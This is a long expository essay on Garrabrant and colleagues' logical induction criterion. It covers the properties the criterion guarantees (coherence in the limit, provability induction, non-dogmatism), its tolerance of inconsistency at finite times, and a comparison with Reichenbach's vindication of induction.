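Rough arithmetic shows why the algorithm is impractical. Suppose that on day 20 the firm trades 20 sentences, and the market maker needs each price to be accurate to about one part in a million. There are then about 10¹²⁰ possible lists of prices, and testing each one means checking about a million combinations of true and false. The list of traders is as big a problem. If the firm lists programs from shortest to longest, a program of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, could be in position 10³⁰. It would not join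 the firm until day 10³⁰, and its weight would then be 2 to the power −10³⁰.

Users also cannot direct the algorithm's computation toward sentences they care about, such as those related to Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). The algorithm has no procedure for prioritizing some computations over others, and it finds useful patterns by trying every trader in turn.

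Better engineering could remove some of this waste, but a polynomial-time market cannot be a logical inductor if its deductive process covers enough arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no computable formula gives the time a logical inductor will take to become confident of a given theorem. A practical version would therefore need a weaker guarantee. They suggest choosing a limited subject and a collection of traders that run in constant or linear time, then looking for prices with gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. This would replace the exhaustive search with a series of small price changes, each intended to reduce the traders' profit. They leave open whether such a system would learn to respect logical patterns in practice.

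Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* is a small package that implements the original algorithm, written for simplicity rather than efficiency. The user supplies a trading algorithm with each new observation, so the package doesn't list every polynomial-time trader. It sets prices to avoid exploitation by the algorithms received so far. Its published example shows the steps running on a real computer, but has only two updates, far too few to test whether the prices predict anything.

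The example shows how crude early prices can be. After the first update, the package gives "the sky is blue" a price of 1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" a price of 0. Someone who sold the first sentence and bought the second at those prices would gain at least a dollar whatever the colour of the sky. After the second update, the prices have swapped and no longer contradict each other.

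## Coherence in the limit and approximate coherence before it

A logical inductor's prices can contradict each other on any given day, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every price converges and that the limiting prices are coherent. They also prove that sequences of related sentences get nearly coherent prices long before those sentences are proved or disproved. These results depend only on the logical induction criterion, so they hold for any algorithm that satisfies it. If a market lacked one of these properties, some polynomial-time trader could keep making profitable bets forever.

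### Why every price settles

A trader can exploit a price that swings between 40 and 60 cents forever by buying at 40 and selling at 60. The same strategy works for any price that never settles. For some p and some ε > 0, such a price falls below p − ε and rises above p + ε infinitely often, so a trader can make at least 2ε per share each time it buys low and sells high.

This trader switches abruptly between buying and selling, which the continuity rule forbids, so the full proof uses a smoother version. If p is 50 cents and ε is 10 cents, the trader starts buying when the price drops below 45 cents and buys up to one full share if it reaches 40. It starts selling above 55 cents and has sold everything by 60. Between 45 and 40 cents, or between 55 and 60, it makes only a fraction of the full trade. For example, if it owns 0.3 shares and the price is 42.5 cents, halfway between 45 and 40,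 it buys half of the 0.7 shares it still has room for.

If the trader made all these trades at exactly 50 cents, it could never lose more than 50 cents, because it never owns more than one share. It actually buys at least 5 cents below that price and sells at least 5 cents above it. The price keeps returning below 40 cents and above 60, so the trader goes from no shares to one and back infinitely often, and its cash grows without limit in every world.

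The trader's program has to contain suitable values of p and ε, but nobody needs to know them, because the criterion covers every polynomial-time trader, including those that happen to contain the right values. The trader also doesn't have to predict when the price will turn, since it trades only after the price has moved.

It follows that every sentence φ has a limit price, written P∞(φ).

### From settled prices to a probability distribution

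Prices can settle without being coherent. For instance, the prices of φ and its negation might both settle at 0.6. To rule this out, Garrabrant and colleagues use a theorem of Gaifman's. By this theorem, limit prices are coherent if theorems have a limit price of 1, refutable sentences have a limit price of 0, and the limit price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of the limit prices of φ and ψ whenever the two are mutually exclusive.

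As in the example of "1+1=2" at 50 cents, if a theorem's price settled below a dollar, a trader could buy a share at a profit every day once the theorem was proved. Likewise, if a refutable sentence's price settled above zero, a trader could sell a share at a profit every day.

If φ and ψ cannot both be true, the price of "φ or ψ" must settle at the sum of their prices, because a trader could exploit any lasting gap. Suppose φ and ψ settle at 30 and 40 cents while "φ or ψ" settles at 60. Each day a trader sells one share of φ and one of ψ for a total of 70 cents, and buys one share of "φ or ψ" for 60. If either sentence is true, the trader owes a dollar on the share it sold and receives a dollar on the share it bought. If neither is true, no share pays out. The trader keeps about 10 cents a day in every case. If "φ or ψ" settled above 70 cents instead, the opposite trades would make money.

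These traders place the same order every day without looking at the prices, so they meet the continuity requirement. They need to start on a suitable day, and their programs can include that day's number as a constant.

The limit prices therefore form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the theory, and P∞(φ) is the total probability of the worlds in which φ is true. Like any coherent assignment, this distribution gives probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 only to sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. For Peano arithmetic, Yuan describes the remaining uncertainty as uncertainty about which of the many structures that satisfy the axioms is the "true" system of whole numbers.

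### Why limit coherence alone is cheap

A reasoner can be coherent in the limit even if, for every program that will halt, it is certain until the program finishes both that the program returns 0 and that it returns 1. Each contradiction lasts only finitely many days, so it doesn't affect the limits. But on any given day, infinitely many programs that will halt have not yet finished, so the reasoner can hold infinitely many such contradictions every day.

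In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues wanted to assign probabilities to claims about computations that take too much computing power to run, such as whether one program will outperform another on a particular dataset. These probabilities are useful for this purpose only if they become reasonable before someone has run both programs.

Their remedy is a condition on whole sequences of sentences. They call a sequence quickly computable if a program can output its nth sentence within a number of steps polynomial in n. Suppose a reasoner's probabilities on day n are given by Mₙ. The reasoner is inductively coherent if its probabilities have the following properties:

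- Mₙ of a fixed contradiction tends to 0.
- If each sentence in a quickly computable sequence provably implies the next, then Mₙ(φₙ) converges.
- If φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ come from quickly computable sequences, and for every n the theory proves that exactly one of the three is true, then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) tends to 1.

The condition on triples is the most powerful. Suppose φₙ and ψₙ are provably equivalent for every n, though the proofs may be enormous. Exactly one of φₙ, "not φₙ" and a contradiction is true, so the sum of their probabilities tends to 1. The same holds for ψₙ, "not φₙ" and a contradiction. Subtracting one sum from the other leaves Mₙ(φₙ) − Mₙ(ψₙ), which therefore tends to 0.

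Triples are also enough for larger sets of alternatives. Suppose a program always returns 0, 1, 2 or 3. The probabilities of "0", "1" and "2 or 3" add up to nearly 1, and so do those of "2", "3" and "neither 2 nor 3". The probabilities of "2 or 3" and "neither 2 nor 3" also add up to nearly 1. Adding the first two totals and subtracting the third cancels the compound claims, so the probabilities of the four outputs add up to nearly 1.

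Inductive coherence implies coherence in the limit, because a sequence that repeats the same sentence forever is quickly computable. It also requires the probabilities of many sentences to improve together. For any quickly computable list of theorems, the nth theorem must have a high probability by day n, for all n past some point, whereas coherence in the limit allows each theorem's probability to stay low until that theorem is proved.

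Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues modified Demski's algorithm to produce probabilities that meet their definition of inductive coherence, but they doubted that meeting it would make a reasoner notice every pattern that a fast program can identify. The logical induction criterion is much stronger and implies all the conditions above, though none of them appears in its definition.

### Learning a theorem before its proof arrives

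Garrabrant and colleagues state most of their results about finite times in terms of the price of the nth sentence on day n. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be a sequence of sentences and p₁, p₂, … a sequence of rational numbers, both of which a program can write out in polynomial time. A market assigns these numbers to the sentences in a timely manner if, for every margin ε > 0, there is a day N such that

|Pₙ(φₙ) − pₙ| < ε for all n > N.

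In the spreadsheet picture, we arrange the rows in the order of the sequence and read down the diagonal. From some point N on, every price on the diagonal is within ε of the right one. The definition sets no limit on how large N may be.

Reading the diagonal is less arbitrary than it looks, because any polynomial pace will do. If a program can write out the whole sequence, it can also write out only the even-numbered sentences or only the odd-numbered ones. Each half goes through the original list twice as fast, so a market that learns every such sequence in a timely manner will eventually handle two new sentences a day. Taking every third sentence, or only those in positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, is faster still.

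The first result of this form, called provability induction, applies to any sequence of sentences φₙ that a program can write out in polynomial time. Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1 if every φₙ is a theorem and to 0 if every φₙ is refutable, however long the proofs are.

To see why, suppose the price of φₙ on day n is below 90 cents for infinitely many n. A trader buys a share of one such theorem, waits until the deductive process has confirmed it, and then buys the next theorem that costs less than 90 cents on its day. The trader never holds more than one unconfirmed share, so it never risks more than a dollar. Every confirmed share earns at least 10 cents, and there is always another to buy. The trader might wait a million days for one proof and a trillion for the next, but the definition of exploitation sets no time limit.

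Garrabrant and colleagues compare the sequence to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without rigorous proof, and the market to G. H. Hardy, who tried to verify them. After checking enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy could reasonably trust later ones that he could not prove. The guarantee covers only sequences in which every sentence is a theorem. If a program produced a million theorems and then a falsehood, the market could still assign that falsehood a high probability.

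The time limit on writing out the sentences also matters. The true statements of the form "the 10ⁿth digit of pi is d" are all theorems, but as far as anyone knows, writing down the correct one for each n requires computing the digit, which takes far longer than polynomial time in n. Provability induction therefore gives no reason to expect the market to assign these statements probabilities near 1 by day n.

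### A program with three possible outputs

Suppose a program takes a whole number n and always returns 0, 1 or 2, but the theory can't prove this in general. It can only prove it for one input at a time, by running the program, which takes 2ⁿ days on input n. On day 20, the output for input 20 is about a million days away.

The sentence "the program returns 0, 1 or 2 on input n" is easy to write for any n, and it is always a theorem, since running the program proves it. Provability induction therefore implies that its price on day n tends to 1. But none of the separate claims that the output is 0, that it is 1 or that it is 2 has to be a theorem for every n, so provability induction does not constrain their prices.

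Suppose that on day 20 the three claims about input 20 cost 50, 40 and 30 cents. A trader sells one share of each and receives $1.20. Until the deductive process lists something relevant, there may be plausible worlds in which the program returns all three outputs at once. In such a world the trader owes $3, so its net worth is −$1.80. Once the program has finished, exactly one claim is true in every plausible world, so the trader owes $1 and keeps 20 cents whichever output appears.

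If the prices add up to 90 cents instead, the trader buys one share of each and eventually makes 10 cents. After each bet settles, it looks for the next input n whose three prices on day n have a sum that differs from $1 by more than a fixed margin. If there are infinitely many such inputs, the trader's profits grow without bound while its risk stays below $2, so it exploits the market. In a logical inductor, the sum of the three prices on day n must therefore tend to 1 as n grows, even though the program's output on input n would take exponentially long to compute.

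The general theorem covers any fixed number k of alternatives. If a program can write out k sequences in polynomial time, and for every n the theory proves that exactly one of the nth sentences is true, then

Pₙ(φₙ¹) + Pₙ(φₙ²) + … + Pₙ(φₙᵏ) tends to 1,

where the raised numbers label the sequences. The market doesn't need to have a proof that the alternatives exclude each other by day n. The proof only has to exist, so that the trader's bet eventually settles.

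### Other constraints, and staying within them

Mutual exclusion is one example of a linear constraint. We can write many logical relationships as inequalities between truth values, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. If a helper program reports an error on input n only when the main program returns 0, then

"the main program returns 0 on n" − "the helper reports an error on n" ≥ 0

in every consistent world. The theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call affine coherence covers all constraints of this kind. Let

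Aₙ = c + a₁φ₁ + … + aₖφₖ

be a combination of sentences for day n. The number of sentences and the coefficients may change from day to day, and the coefficients may even vary continuously with the market's prices. A polynomial-time program must be able to write the combinations out, and the sizes of the coefficients, including c, must have a total that never exceeds some fixed bound. We can value Aₙ in a world by putting in truth values, at the day's prices by putting in Pₙ, or in the limit by putting in P∞. The theorem states that

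lim inf (lowest value of Aₙ in any consistent world) ≤ lim inf P∞(Aₙ) ≤ lim inf Pₙ(Aₙ),

and that

lim sup Pₙ(Aₙ) ≤ lim sup P∞(Aₙ) ≤ lim sup (highest value of Aₙ in any consistent world).

The lim inf of a sequence is the highest level that it eventually stays above, give or take any small margin, and the lim sup is the lowest level that it eventually stays below, with the same allowance. If Aₙ must logically lie within some range, then its value at the limit prices lies within that range, and its value at the prices on day n comes to lie there too. In the helper example, the day-n price of "the main program returns 0 on n" can fall below the day-n price of "the helper reports an error on n" only by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows.

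The middle term makes the theorem stronger than this. Suppose each Aₙ is a single undecidable sentence, so logic allows it any value from 0 to 1, but its limit price is always between 0.3 and 0.4. For large n, the price of Aₙ on day n must also be in that range or extremely close to it. In general, prices on the diagonal approximately satisfy both the logical constraints and any tighter bounds that hold for the limit prices.

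The coefficients must be bounded because small errors add up. If a lottery has 1,000 tickets and each price is too high by a tenth of a cent, the total is a dollar too high. The theorem covers a fixed number of alternatives, or the average price of a growing number of sentences, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the sum of n prices on day n as n grows.

These results concern the price of the nth sentence on day n. The theorem on persistence of knowledge also covers later days. Take a sequence of sentences φₙ and a sequence of rational numbers pₙ, both of which a program can write out in polynomial time. If P∞(φₙ) − pₙ tends to 0, then the largest gap between Pₘ(φₙ) and pₙ on any day m from day n onwards also tends to 0. So for large n, a theorem in such a sequence has a price near 1 on day n and every day after it. A version for combinations of sentences gives the same result for sums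 of prices. In the three-output example, the prices for input n sum to nearly 1 throughout the 2ⁿ days of waiting.

### Satisfying the constraints without knowing the answers

A reasoner that learns that exactly one of the three outputs is correct cannot tell from that alone which one it is. Prices of 100%, 0% and 0% satisfy this constraint perfectly but are completely wrong if the program returns 2. Prices of a third each also satisfy it.

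The sum of the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth values, a common measure of error, shows roughly how much the constraint helps. If the output is 0, the prices of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 have an error of 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.50. Lowering all three by the same amount until they add up to 1 gives roughly 0.43, 0.33 and 0.23, and an error of about 0.487. The error also falls by about 0.013 if the output is 1 or 2, so the reasoner is certain to improve without knowing anything about the program. But learning the output would reduce the error much more, to zero.

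Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the same point with groups of seven sentences in which exactly three are true, but it is hard to tell which. A logical inductor learns to make the seven prices add up to about $3. With no information to distinguish the sentences, it might price each at about 43 cents. When the deductive process refutes one sentence, the prices of the other six must still add up to about $3, so their average rises to about 50 cents. Evidence about one sentence therefore affects the prices of the others well before the deductive process settles them.

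The criterion also requires sensible prices when the only pattern to find is an overall frequency. Suppose no method available to the traders can pick out an infinite subsequence of the claims "the 10ⁿth digit of pi is a 7" in which the proportion of true claims differs from a tenth. Then the price of the nth claim on day n tends to 10 cents, a price that exact coherence rules out. The assumption about pi is only a plausible guess, since, as Yuan notes, nobody has even proven that the digits of pi are evenly distributed in the long run.

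Some patterns usually hold, and so fall between strict logical relationships and mere frequencies. In the discussion below Yuan's article, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, considered two sequences of hard mathematical claims about different subjects, in which the nth claims are usually both true or both false. He wrote that a logical inductor will learn to give the paired claims similar prices, except where it can predict that they differ. He saw this as a limited way of detecting analogies in mathematics. Another commenter, Mike Shulman, doubted that many of the analogies mathematicians use could be written as two fast-growing lists that match item by item. His doubt seems right, and it also applies to the other theorems in this section. They cover any pattern that a fast program can write down, but a reasoner may care about a relationship that doesn't belong to any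 obvious sequence.

### Caution about sentences without a proof

The limit price P∞(φ) is 1 if the theory proves φ, 0 if it refutes φ, and strictly between 0 and 1 if it does neither. The theorem on non-dogmatism covers the last case. The trader that halves its spending as the price of an undecidable sentence falls keeps the limit above 0, and a similar trader that sells as the price rises keeps it below 1.

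In the three-output example, the general claim that the program returns 0, 1 or 2 on every input is true. By hypothesis, Peano arithmetic does not prove this claim, and it does not refute it either, assuming that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. The limit price of the general claim is therefore strictly between 0 and 1, even though the price of the instance for input n is close to 1 on day n and the price of every instance converges to 1.

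Gaifman proposed that a good reasoner should become certain of a true generalisation as it sees all the instances. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that logical inductors fail this test, and note that no computable method of refining probabilities can both pass it and be coherent in the limit.

The consistency of Peano arithmetic is another example. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then by Gödel's incompleteness theorem it cannot prove its own consistency, so the limit price of that claim is below 1. But prices do approach 1 when the claim covers only proofs up to a computable bound on length. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of the claim that no proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic has f(n) symbols or fewer tends to 1.

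The doubt can be extremely small. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if the theory does not refute φ, then

P∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ)),

where κ(φ) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, and C is a positive constant that is the same for all sentences. A sentence that takes 100 bits to describe is only sure of a price above C divided by about 10³⁰.

A market could be cautious about each single sentence and still rule out a whole theory. ZFC, the standard set of axioms for set theory, has infinitely many axioms. If a reasoner that starts with only the rules of logic gave each axiom an independent probability of 50%, the probability that all of them are true would be zero. Another theorem shows that the limit prices instead give a positive probability to all the axioms being true together, provided that ZFC is consistent. The same holds for any consistent set of axioms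 that a program can list.

### Which distributions can be limits

Logical inductors are non-dogmatic, so none converges to a distribution that is certain of an undecidable sentence, even if that distribution is coherent. Most coherent distributions are not the limit of any logical inductor. Every logical inductor is a computable sequence, and there are only as many computer programs as whole numbers. There are more coherent distributions than programs, because mixing two distinct ones in different proportions gives different coherent distributions, and there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than whole numbers.

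A stranger result comes from the forum post *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*. Suppose a reasoner could somehow skip to the end and post the limit prices P∞ on every day from the start. It would be coherent at every moment, which is more than any logical inductor can manage over arithmetic. But a polynomial-time trader could exploit it. (P∞ is not computable over arithmetic, so it couldn't be a market in the strict sense anyway. The result still holds if we drop that requirement.)

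The argument requires an infinite list of sentences such that, for any m, all 2ᵐ ways of assigning true or false to the first m sentences are consistent with the theory's axioms. Exactly one of these assignments is correct. According to the post, the incompleteness theorem provides something like this list for any suitable theory.

The prices of "the first sentence is true" and "the first sentence is false" add up to a dollar, so one of them costs at most 50 cents. A trader buys a share of the cheaper one. The prices of the two ways to continue that pattern of truth values add up to the price of the pattern, so the cheaper continuation costs at most 25 cents. The trader buys a share of that too, then a share of the cheaper continuation at length three for at most 12.5 cents, and so on, never spending more than a dollar in total. Since no pattern is ever refuted, there is always a plausible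 world in which every share the trader has bought is worth a dollar. After m purchases, its net worth in that world is at least m − 1 dollars, which grows without limit as m increases.

A trader that always buys the cheaper of two continuations violates the continuity rule, because its order changes abruptly when the cheaper one changes. It can fix this by splitting its order when the two prices are very close, and narrowing the gap that counts as close each day. Because the prices never change, it can later swap one continuation for the other without a loss. For any given pair, it holds only one of them after finitely many days. If it also moves on to longer patterns slowly enough, its program stays within polynomial time.

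The plan must fail against a real logical inductor. The prices of long patterns are still moving when the trader has to choose between them, so it can pay well above the limit price or lose money when it reverses its choice.

The result does little to discredit the limit prices, because the trader wins in a world where the less likely continuation turns out to be true every time. Under the limit distribution, the probability that the first m choices are all correct is at most 2⁻ᵐ, and the trader's expected profit is zero. The trader counts as exploiting the prices only because the criterion depends on its best plausible outcome, however improbable. Still, the result means that the criterion does not simply measure how close prices are to their limits. A reasoner that started with the limit prices and never changed them would fail the criterion, while a logical inductor with very poor early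 prices can satisfy it.

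## How much inconsistency the criterion allows at any finite time

The logical induction criterion sets no limit on how bad a market's prices can be on finitely many days. As the example of day 23 showed, a logical inductor remains one even if someone ruins its prices on those days. Garrabrant and colleagues call this closure under finite perturbations. A logical inductor could therefore price "1+1=2" at zero and "1+1=3" at a dollar for its first billion days.

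Changing a market's prices on finitely many days cannot make a logical inductor fail the criterion or make a failing market satisfy it. To prove this, suppose a trader exploits a market, and suppose someone then changes that market's prices on some of the days before day N. We can write a second trader whose program contains a table of the original prices for those days. Wherever the first trader's formula refers to an early price, the second trader uses the price in the table. From day N onwards, the two traders place identical orders at identical prices, so their net worths can differ only by a fixed amount that arose before day N. The second trader therefore exploits the changed market. The same argument works in the other direction.

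The criterion allows a logical inductor to break Cromwell's rule, the statistician Dennis Lindley's maxim that a reasoner should assign probability 0 only to logically false statements and probability 1 only to logically true ones. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that a logical inductor may occasionally be completely certain of something false, such as that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four. For a reasoner that changes its mind only by Bayes' theorem, such a mistake would be permanent, because no evidence can move a probability away from 0 or 1. A logical inductor can correct the mistake, since it can assign a sentence probability 0 one day and 0.97 the next.

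The criterion is much stricter about mistakes that never stop. Suppose a program can quickly list a sequence of theorems, and a market prices the nth theorem at 50 cents on day n and at a dollar from day n+1. Each mistake lasts only a day, but a trader can exploit the market by buying each theorem at 50 cents and selling it the next day for a dollar, never risking more than 50 cents. This market therefore fails the criterion, while one that is wrong about simple sums for a billion days and then behaves well satisfies it, even though the first would be much more useful to anyone consulting it within a human lifetime.

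### Why no finite record can settle the matter

Even a complete record of a market's prices up to day n is not enough to tell whether the market meets the criterion. If the market posts the prices of some logical inductor from day n+1 on, it differs from that logical inductor on at most n days, so it meets the criterion. If it instead prices every sentence at 50 cents from day n+1 on, a trader can exploit it by buying "1+1=2" every day, so it fails the criterion.

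No finite record of prices can settle whether a market meets the logical induction criterion. A market may still fail after a thousand years of sensible prices, and it may still pass after one trader has gotten a billion dollars ahead, since that trader's winnings could stop growing.

The criterion is a condition on programs. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that their algorithm meets it by reasoning about how the algorithm works, without needing to run it. But there is no general method for finding such proofs. Henry Rice proved in the 1950s that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Some programs are logical inductors and others are not, so no program can correctly decide in every case whether a given program is one.

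Checking a reasoner's forecasts against the truth does not solve the problem. A reasoner is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims it gives a probability of 80% are true, and similarly for other probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences that makes a sensible reasoner look badly calibrated for very long periods. The sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a cluster are true if a certain digit of pi is even and false if it is odd. The digits are too far out for anyone to compute in time, so 50% is the right probability for each sentence.

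Suppose all billion sentences in the tenth cluster turn out to be true. By the end of that cluster, at least 90% of all the sentences so far are true, but the reasoner has given each a probability of 50%. If the sentences in the eleventh cluster are all false, then by its end at least 90% of the sentences so far are false. For sequences like this, the theorem on unbiasedness guarantees only that the average gap between probability and truth returns close to zero infinitely often. In between, the gap can stay large for any length of time.

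### Each contradiction goes, but others remain

Any particular inconsistency in a logical inductor's prices is temporary. If the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to $1.30 today, their sum will converge to $1, because the limit prices are coherent. From some day on, the sum will always be within a cent of $1.

But the reasoner as a whole is inconsistent every day. On any given day, the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct gives only finitely many sentences a price above zero. The language has infinitely many sentences, so there are always infinitely many pairs in which a sentence and its negation both have a price of zero. A customer who could pick any sentence could buy one share of each for nothing, on any day, and be sure of a dollar. Infinitely many theorems also have a price of zero each day, including "1+1=2" with a long enough even number of "not"s in front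 of it.

The default price of zero is only a convenience, but changing it would not make the prices coherent. With a default of 50 cents, an untraded sentence and its untraded negation would add up to a dollar, but an untraded "φ and not φ" would also cost 50 cents, although it can never be true. Every logical inductor over arithmetic is incoherent on every day, because each day's prices are computable and no computable probabilities are coherent over arithmetic.

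These permanent contradictions do not let a trader exploit the market, because the sentences involved keep changing. A trader might try to buy a new sentence and its negation each day, choosing longer and longer sentences in the hope of finding pairs that still cost nothing. Once that trader has joined the trading firm, the firm's orders include its chosen pair, so the market maker must account for that pair when setting prices. The pairs that still cost nothing that day are ones that no trader in the firm has ordered.

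A human user, however, is not in the firm. On day 1,000 the firm contains only the first thousand programs, most of which will be trivial or produce no valid orders. Someone who asked the algorithm about a well-known conjecture that day would probably find both the conjecture and its negation priced at zero. The theorem on affine coherence ensures that contradictions shrink along any sequence a fast program can write out, but it does not guarantee that the algorithm will have reached a user's question by the day they ask it.

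### How long learning takes

Timely learning requires prices to stay within a given margin after some day N, but its definition sets no limit on N. The criterion alone cannot set one either, because the class of logical inductors is closed under finite perturbations. For any proposed limit, we can take a logical inductor, set all its prices to zero up to that day, and get another logical inductor that has learned nothing by then.

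A bound might still exist for a particular logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long the market takes to compute each day's prices and how fast those prices approach their limits, but leave its size as an open problem. They do prove that no computable function gives, for every theorem φ and margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε.

To see why, suppose there were such a function f. For any sentence φ, we could run two searches in parallel, one for a proof of φ and the other for a whole number b and a day n later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b. If φ is a theorem, the first search will succeed and the second never will, because f guarantees a higher price on all those days. If φ is not a theorem, its limit price is below a dollar by the theorem on non-dogmatism, so the second search will eventually succeed.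 One search always finishes, so we could determine whether φ is a theorem by seeing which one does. No program can do this for every sentence of arithmetic, so f cannot be computable.

This result is less damaging to logical induction than it sounds, because it applies to any computable reasoner that reserves certainty for what it can prove. The argument uses only the facts that the prices are computable, that the prices of theorems approach a dollar and that the prices of other sentences do not. Even a plain search for proofs has no computable bound on how long it will take to find one. The result rules out only a bound that covers all theorems, so some easier class could still have a useful one. A more serious gap is that Garrabrant and colleagues give no such bound for any class, however simple.

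### A cap on what a trader can win

Their algorithm does come with one guarantee that applies on every day, although they do not present it as a result in its own right. It follows from the two bounds in the proof that no trader exploits the market. The trading firm gains less than a dollar in total, but its net worth is at least 2 to the power −(k+b) times that of the kth trader's copy with a budget of b dollars, minus $2. Putting these together gives

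2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾ × (the copy's net worth) − 2 < 1,

so that

the copy's net worth < 3 · 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ.

If a trader's net loss never reaches b dollars in any plausible world, the cap applies to all its gains from day k, the day it joins the firm. The caps for a budget of one dollar are as follows:

| Position on the list | Most the trader can ever be ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | $12 |
| 10 | $6,144 |
| 20 | about $6.3 million |
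| 100 | about $8 × 10³⁰ |

The criterion alone does not imply this cap. If the algorithm's prices all dropped to zero on day 23 alone, a trader near the top of the list could exceed its cap by buying a million shares of "1+1=2", but the market would still be a logical inductor. Unlike the criterion, the cap can be tested on a finite record. If the first trader on the list has never been a dollar down and is now $50 ahead, the prices did not come from this algorithm with that list of traders.

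The cap also limits how many mistakes a trader can profit from. For example, a trader might work through a list of theorems, holding at most one unproven share at a time. It buys a full share if the price is 80 cents or less, a smaller fraction at prices between 80 and 90 cents, and nothing at 90 cents or more. It is never down by a dollar or more, and it makes at least 20 cents on each full share once the theorem is proved. Dividing the cap by 20 cents shows that it can make this profit fewer than 30 · 2ᵏ times. This limit is 60 for the trader in position 1 and about 31 million for the trader in position 20. For a 100-bit program, which could be in position 10³⁰, the limit has about 3 × 10²⁹ digits.

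Even the limit of 60 is weaker than it looks, because it applies to purchases rather than days. While the trader waits for a proof, the market can misprice every other theorem on the list without the trader profiting. Suppose the nth theorem is proved on day 2ⁿ. The trader buys on day 1, then on days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. Its sixth purchase comes on day 2 to the power 65,536, a number with nearly 20,000 digits. The market could have mispriced every theorem on the list until then, and the trader would have made only 6 of the 60 purchases.

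A larger budget doesn't help much, because with $10 the trader could hold at least ten unproven shares at once, but its cap would be 512 times as high. A cleverer trader might do better, for example by selling its shares when the price rises instead of waiting for proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose simple traders for their proof sketches and that others would exploit the same mistakes faster. The cap is also only an upper limit, and the market may make far fewer mistakes than it allows, though the number can't be determined from the proof.

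### Reichenbach and the long run

Philosophers of science had a similar argument decades earlier about whether long-run success can justify a method. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach defended predicting the future from observed frequencies. His rule was to estimate the long-run proportion of white swans as m/n if m of the n swans seen so far are white, and to keep correcting the estimate as we see more. If the proportion settles to a limit, the estimates will eventually come within any given margin of it and stay there. Reichenbach did not claim to know that the proportion would settle, but if it doesn't, there is no limit for any method to find.

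*Going For Broke* (2010), a paper on the theory of argument, sums up Reichenbach's reasoning as the claim that if anything will work, induction will. It treats this as an argument from desperation, which can be strong in the right conditions, but argues that his case meets only some of them.

But infinitely many other rules have the same guarantee. One of them estimates that 90% of swans are white for the first million swans, whatever their colours, and then uses the observed proportion, m/n. Another always adds 1/n to the observed proportion. Both converge to the right answer whenever Reichenbach's rule does. For any finite series of estimates, however silly, some rule makes exactly those estimates and still converges. Convergence therefore gives no reason to prefer m/n after any finite number of observations.

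Wesley Salmon, a former student of Reichenbach's, tried to solve this difficulty by adding requirements that would exclude the rival rules. One of the two he used in *On vindicating induction* (1963), the normalizing conditions, requires the estimates to behave like proportions at every stage, so that they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 over a complete set of alternatives. This rules out adding 1/n to the observed proportion, because after ten swans, all white, the estimate would be 110%.

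Salmon's other requirement, linguistic invariance, is that an estimate should not depend on the language used to describe the evidence. The rule (m+1)/(n+c) fails this requirement, where m is the number of balls of a given colour among n drawn and c is the number of colours we distinguish. If three of the first four balls from an urn are red, and we describe balls only as "red" or "not red", the rule gives 4/6, or about 67%, for red. If we divide "not red" into "blue" and "green", it gives 4/7, or about 57%, although the balls are the same. Reichenbach's rule gives 75% in both cases. But requirements about language make it hard to decide which descriptions to admit, and Salmon had to restrict the descriptions to keep Reichenbach's rule from contradicting itself.

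In *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction* (1991), Salmon conceded that Reichenbach's arguments had not persuaded most other philosophers, but he still thought the arguments addressed a real problem.

Closure under finite perturbations is an exact version of the objection to Reichenbach. For any finite time, a logical inductor can have any computable prices, just as a convergent rule can make any estimates. Salmon's remedy is only partly available here, because his normalizing conditions require a form of coherence at every moment. Unlike estimates from counting swans, computable prices over arithmetic cannot meet that requirement.

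Reichenbach's guarantee, however, concerns a single quantity that a rule approaches over time, and a bad start only makes a convergent rule slow. The logical induction criterion covers infinitely many sentences, and a market fails it by continuing to make new mistakes of the same detectable kind, even if it corrects each one. Once a logical inductor has got past a bad start, it will price new theorems of a familiar kind well before anyone proves them. This makes the long-run guarantee more useful once it takes effect, but doesn't tell us when that will be.

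### What defenders can reply

Defenders of the criterion can treat it as a necessary condition for good reasoning, one that some bad reasoners may also meet. Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that it captures part of what good reasoning is. The criterion can still help us judge designs. If we can show from a program's code that it will make a certain kind of mistake forever, and that a fast trader could profit from the mistake, then the program fails the criterion and we know what is wrong with it.

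The criterion is also doubtful as a necessary condition. A reasoner that runs for a century and is then switched off has only a finite record, so whether it meets the criterion depends on how we decide it would have continued. Over arithmetic, any market that computes its prices in polynomial time fails the criterion, as does a reasoner that posts the coherent limit prices from the start. Since every efficient reasoner fails the criterion, meeting it cannot be necessary for reasoning well with limited resources. Restricting the traders to faster programs would allow some efficient markets to meet the criterion, but it would be no more informative about a finite record.

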